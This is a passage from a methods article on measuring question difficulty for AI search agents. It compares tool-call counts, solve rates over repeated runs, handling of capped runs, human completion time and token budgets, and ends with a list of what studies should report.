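In *E-Bench*, Kimi-K3 and Grok-4.5 each made about 60 calls per task on the 265 tasks mentioned above, but Kimi-K3 took 12.9 turns and Grok-4.5 took 30.4 because it made fewer calls per turn. This helps explain why Grok-4.5 averaged 1.12 million tokens per task, compared with 0.44 million for models that made at least four calls per turn. Over the full benchmark, however, Grok-4.5 cost less per task than Kimi-K3 ($0.50 compared with $0.63) because its tokens were cheaper.

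Claude Opus 4.8 made slightly fewer calls than either of the other two models on the shared tasks, but cost $3.40 per task on the full benchmark. A price cut would lower that cost without making any task easier. A study that weights calls by price should therefore also publish the unweighted counts, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

### Comparing questions within one set-up

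The most useful fix for ranking questions by difficulty is to run one model on every question with the same reasoning setting, tools, budget and document collection, then compare its counts. If the agent always puts three queries in each call, its counts are all too low by the same factor, so the order of the questions doesn't change.

Even with one model and one set of tools, call counts can hide much of a large difference in work between tasks if the agent groups its calls differently from one question to the next. Zheng and colleagues found that models tended to write code for the tasks that took the most calls, and often made ordinary calls on the easier ones. Using code brought the number of logged calls on the heavy tasks close to the number on the light ones.

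Logging each operation inside the code would reveal more of that difference, but the resulting ranking of questions would still apply only to that set-up. Adding a *find* tool, for example, may save many calls on a question whose answer is deep in a long report and none on a question whose answer appears in the first search result. The two questions could then swap places in the ranking.

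## Measuring difficulty with solve rates, human time and effort together

Tool-call counts don't measure how often an agent gets each question right, even when one model answers every question with the same tools. Researchers can measure this by running the agent many times on each question and recording its successes. They can also time people on the same questions, or count tokens as well as calls.

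| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | How often a given agent gets the answer right | How much work a right answer takes, and any difference among questions that the agent always or never solves |
| Human time | How long the work takes a skilled person, whatever agent is under test | Tasks that are easy for people but hard for agents, or the reverse |
| Tokens | Reading and reasoning as well as tool use | Whether the extra reading and reasoning helped |
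| Tool calls | How often the agent went outside for information | Reasoning between calls, the size of each call, and failure |

### Sixteen attempts at each question

Li and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B 16 times on each of OpenResearcher's roughly 6,000 questions. The model succeeded in 56.7% of its attempts but solved 79.2% of the questions at least once, so a single attempt per question would have missed many that it could solve.

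The model's solve rate was near 0% on over 20% of the questions and near 100% on about 30%, with a median of 68.8%, or 11 successes in 16 attempts. It failed all 16 attempts on about one in five questions. If every question had a solve rate of 56.7%, the chance of failing all 16 attempts on a given question would be 0.433¹⁶, or less than two in a million, and the model would almost certainly have solved every question at least once.

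DeepResearch-9K uses only one attempt per question, so the same average solve rate could come from 6,000 moderately hard questions or from a mixture of trivial and impossible ones.

Even 16 attempts give only a rough estimate of the solve rate for a single question. If the agent succeeds 8 times, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. If its true rate is 10%, it still has a 19% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so some of the questions that look impossible can be solved with more attempts.

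Call counts are most useful for comparing questions that the model almost always solves. Solve rates can't separate these questions, but one may take 5 calls and another 60. Nearly all of these runs succeed, so failures and caps barely distort the counts. If the model never solves a question, the counts measure only how many calls it made before stopping. Someone then has to try a stronger model or check the question by hand to find out whether it is hard or its official answer is wrong.

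### Two questions and a cap of 50

Averaging call counts is harder when some runs fail. Suppose an agent attempts two questions ten times each, with a cap of 50 calls per run. It solves question X in nine runs, each after 12 calls, and in the tenth run gives a wrong answer after 22 calls. It solves question Y in two runs, after 8 and 10 calls, and reaches the cap without an answer in the other eight.

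| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 90% | 20% |
| Average calls in successful runs | 12 | 9 |
| Average calls in all runs | 13 | 41.8 |
| Calls in all runs per correct answer | 14.4 | 209 |

Y looks easier when only successful runs are counted. Averaging over all runs puts the questions in a more sensible order, but Y's average then depends mostly on the cap, because 400 of its 418 calls come from runs that the cap ended. If those runs would also have failed with higher caps, Y's average would rise to 81.8 with a cap of 100 and 161.8 with a cap of 200.

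The last row of the table adapts a measure from Holmes and Schmitt's *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which studied 3,840 attempts by AI systems at mathematical programming puzzles. They divide the tokens used in all attempts at a problem by the number of successes. They point out that counting only successful attempts would favor a model that commits to one plan early and stops when the plan fails. In their data, the median failed attempt also used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one.

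This measure is a reasonable estimate of the number of calls needed per correct answer, but it still depends on the cap and becomes erratic when successes are rare. If Y's 10-call run had also reached the cap, the estimate would have jumped from 209 calls to 458. Holmes and Schmitt limit this instability by leaving out any problem that a model solves in fewer than half of its attempts, a filter that would exclude Y.

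Which question is easier can also depend on the tool-call budget. If the agent searched in the same way under a cap of 10 calls, it would solve Y in two of its ten runs and X in none. With a cap of 12 or more, it would solve X far more often than Y. Plotting the share of runs solved at each budget would show this change, which a single average would hide.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), use a curve of this kind for tokens. For tasks that are simply right or wrong, it is

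*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ · **1**{ *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t* }

Here *N* is the number of runs, *s*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *κ*ᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first succeeded. The same formula works for calls. Y's curve is 0% through 7 calls, 10% at 8 and 9, and 20% from 10 to 50. The curve ends at 50 calls because the runs contain no information about larger budgets.

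McFadyen and colleagues also split performance into reach (which tasks a model can solve at all), reliability (how often it solves them) and efficiency (how many tokens a solution takes). They count a task as within reach only if at least two separate runs solve it, so a single lucky guess isn't enough. Y would pass that test and score better than X on efficiency, so a reader has to look at efficiency and reliability together.

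### What to do with runs that the cap cut off

Statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem in medical studies, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. A standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Applied to search runs, it gives the share still unsolved after *b* calls as

∏ (1 − *d*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ), for every *j* up to *b*

where *n*ⱼ is the number of runs still going just before call *j*, and *d*ⱼ is the number that succeed on that call. A run that the cap cuts off counts as unsolved for as long as it lasted and then drops out of the calculation. By this method, the median number of calls to a solution is 12 for X and "more than 50" for Y, which ranks the questions correctly without treating the cap as a measurement.

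The method is more useful when runs end at different points. Suppose a server fault had stopped four of Y's eight failed runs after 9 calls. One of ten runs succeeds on the 8th call, and one of the five still going succeeds on the 10th. The estimated share still unsolved is then

9/10 × 4/5 = 72%

so the estimated solve rate at 10 calls is 28%, compared with 20% from a plain count. The higher figure is sensible if the fault struck at random, because the four interrupted runs had the same chance of success as the ones that continued.

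The calculation is badly wrong if the agent quit because it was stuck. Suppose it gave up after 9 calls in all eight failed runs, and a researcher treated those runs as cut off. Only one run would remain at the 10th call, when it succeeds. The estimated unsolved share would be 9/10 × 0/1 = 0, which implies that the agent always solves Y within 10 calls, although it solved Y in only two of ten attempts. The method assumes that the runs that stopped would have done as well as the one that continued, but a stuck agent would probably have done worse.

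Researchers should therefore treat a run as censored only when something outside the search ended it, such as a cap or a server fault. If the agent gives up or answers wrongly, the run has failed and should stay in the total. This gives Y the correct solve rate of 20% at 10 calls.

Some endings are harder to classify. Software stops a run that overflows the model's context, but this tends to happen when the agent was already struggling. Li and colleagues removed such runs from their data, so their solve rates may be slightly too high. An agent that knows its budget may also guess just before the cap, which turns a cut-off run into a wrong answer. Calculating the solve rate with all doubtful cases counted as failures, and again with them all counted as successes, gives a range. For Y with an unlimited budget, the range would be 20% to 100%, because ten runs with this cap are very little evidence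 of how often the agent would succeed with a much larger one.

Pooling different questions can also make an agent seem to search worse as it goes on, even if its chance of success per call never changes on any question. For example, if half the runs are on an easy question, where each call has a 20% chance of finding the answer, and half are on a hard one, where each call has a 1% chance, then 10.5% of the runs succeed on the first call. By the 11th call, most runs on the easy question have finished, so only 3.0% of the remaining runs succeed on that call.

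*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a related result for curves that plot an agent's success against the time that tasks take people. If some tasks are riskier than others, tasks with a constant risk of failure can produce the same curve as tasks whose risk falls as the agent gets further into them. The curve's shape therefore doesn't establish that the risk falls, though some analysts have inferred this from it.

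Repeated runs help separate these explanations. If an agent solves every task half the time, two runs at the same task will both succeed in 25% of cases. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed in 50% of cases. With one run per task, the success rate is 50% either way.

Zhao also found, in four experiments with two open models, that asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on the steps that both versions of the task shared. This is a reason not to treat the start of a long task as if it were a short task.

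### Human time and METR's task estimates

Human time is useful because an agent's stopping habits can't affect it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses it to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures.

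Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR obtained these times for the 228 software tasks in an earlier version. Several engineers attempted each task, typically about four times in all. METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that is less affected by very long times. METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

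Averaging only the successful attempts can make a hard task look short, as it did with Y. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so this error affects estimates of task difficulty more than the trend.

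METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still uses human time as its measure of difficulty. METR scored each task by how long human testers took to finish it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks, and tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original set. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, so errors in the longest estimates affect the scores of the best models most.

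Nguyen and Fithian tested how well human time predicts difficulty for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 models, using item-response theory, a method that test designers use to measure students and exam questions together. In its simplest form, the probability *p* that model *j* solves task *i* follows

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *α*ⱼ − *βθ*ᵢ

where *α*ⱼ is the model's ability, *θ*ᵢ is the task's difficulty, and *β* sets how strongly difficulty affects success. A task gets a high difficulty if even able models tend to fail it. The estimate doesn't depend on how long any agent ran before it stopped, although a tight cap can still turn successes into failures.

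Over the full range of tasks, difficulty rose with human time. But the relationship was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so human time was of little use for ranking tasks in that range. People took about 6 to 17 minutes on GAIA's questions, which is within the range. The same pattern may not hold for GAIA, since its questions aren't software tasks, but it is a reason not to rank such questions by differences of a few minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also note that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos.

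In their data, when one model repeatedly attempted the same task, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The standard fit, which treats the attempts as independent, predicts about 60%. Further attempts by the same model therefore often add little information, and testing a different model may reveal more about how hard a task is in general.

### Tokens and human time in the AISI study

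AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) provides the best evidence that effort tracks difficulty. AISI used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own security tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system to find hidden text. For each task, it plotted the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it against the time a skilled person would need. The software runs came from 20 models and the security runs from 11.

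The token minimum rose with human time roughly as a power law:

tokens = *a* × (human time)^*b*

In both sets, the fitted exponent *b* was roughly 0.7 to 1.0. When a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent uses about five times as many tokens if *b* is 0.7 and ten times as many if *b* is 1.0.

The successful run that uses the fewest tokens contains less waste than a typical one, so AISI suggests that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens. This is a stronger argument than one based on average effort, but the fitted exponent may be somewhat inaccurate. More models solve the short tasks, so those tasks have more chances to produce a success with unusually few tokens, which would make the fitted line too steep. Caps on token use have the opposite effect because they remove successes that use many tokens on long tasks.

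If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed cap will cut off the longest ones first. Suppose a one-hour task takes at least 2 million tokens to solve, and that this minimum grows as a power of task length. A cap of 10 million would then allow tasks of up to 5 hours if the exponent is 1.0, and about 10 hours if it is 0.7. An agent would fail any longer task, however capable it was.

In AISI's security tests, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget reached at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A researcher who saw only the results from the lower budget would have thought that many of the longer tasks were beyond the models' ability.

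This evidence is indirect for search agents because AISI counted tokens, not tool calls, and neither set contained BrowseComp-style search questions, where a person may spend hours on unlucky guesses. The analysis included only tasks that some agent had solved, so it can't show how much effort unsolved tasks need. Individual tasks also varied widely around the trend, so a token count is a much poorer guide to one task than to a large group.

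In the Project Euler study, Holmes and Schmitt compared the tokens per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, tokens rose as human time to the power 0.64. Human time explained 54% of the variation in tokens per correct answer (with both on logarithmic scales), and the remaining 46% was scatter. The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 models. This extends the pattern to mathematical puzzles, but again only to problems that the models could usually solve.

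A longer task also isn't necessarily harder at each step. Copying 200 records takes about ten times as long as copying 20, for a person or an agent, but each record is equally easy. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from cases where an agent needs extra computation to reach the limit of its ability. It predicts that a model's costs will rise in proportion to task length at first, then much faster as tasks approach that limit. AISI's results could come largely from the first part of that curve, which would make tokens a better measure of a task's size than of how likely an agent is to fail it.

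Some evidence suggests that an agent's effort on a given task is fairly stable. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in two agent evaluations that the tokens needed to solve a particular task varied within a narrow range on a logarithmic scale. If tool calls on search questions behave similarly, a handful of successful runs would be enough to estimate how many calls a success usually takes, but not how often the agent succeeds.

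### What to report alongside call counts

A study that uses call counts to describe difficulty should publish at least five things:

1. **The solve rate over repeated attempts, with the number of attempts.** One attempt per question can't distinguish a question that the agent solves half the time from one that it always or never solves, and OpenResearcher contains many questions at both extremes.
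2. **The spread of calls, separately for solved and failed runs.** A combined average hides the difference between X and Y. Averages can mislead even within one group, because a minority of very long runs can raise them well above the typical count, as happened with OpenResearcher's successful runs.
3. **The share of runs cut off by the cap.** This should exclude runs in which the agent gave up or answered wrongly. If 80% of the runs on a question reached the cap, as with Y, their average length is mainly a fact about the cap.
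4. **Accuracy at several budgets.** McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. A score at one budget can't show which of these situations applies.
5. **The tool setup.** This includes the tools, the retriever, the documents, the model's reasoning setting and what counts as one call, since a change in any of them can alter the counts on the same questions.

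The study should also explain how it scores a run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and gave credit if any of them was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

Researchers can measure accuracy at several budgets without new runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, takes finished runs and works out which would still have succeeded under a lower limit. This keeps the model, the task and the run the same, so chance differences between runs can't affect the comparison. But the method can't show what would have happened under a higher limit. DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on one set of tasks, and the paper warns that this was because its original runs had a low limit.

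The method also assumes that the agent would have searched the same way under the lower limit. That is reasonable if the agent doesn't know its budget. An agent that can see how many calls remain may answer sooner when it has fewer, so a researcher has to run it separately at each budget. Li and colleagues did this on BrowseComp-Plus by varying the maximum number of turns, and found that accuracy began to level off beyond roughly 100 turns.

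Repeated attempts are the most expensive item on the list, since ten attempts at each of 1,000 questions means 10,000 runs. A team that can't afford this could run a random sample of 100 questions ten times each and the other 900 once, for a total of 1,900 runs. If tool-call counts from single runs rank the sampled questions very differently from their solve rates over ten runs, the team shouldn't use single-run counts as difficulty labels for the other 900.
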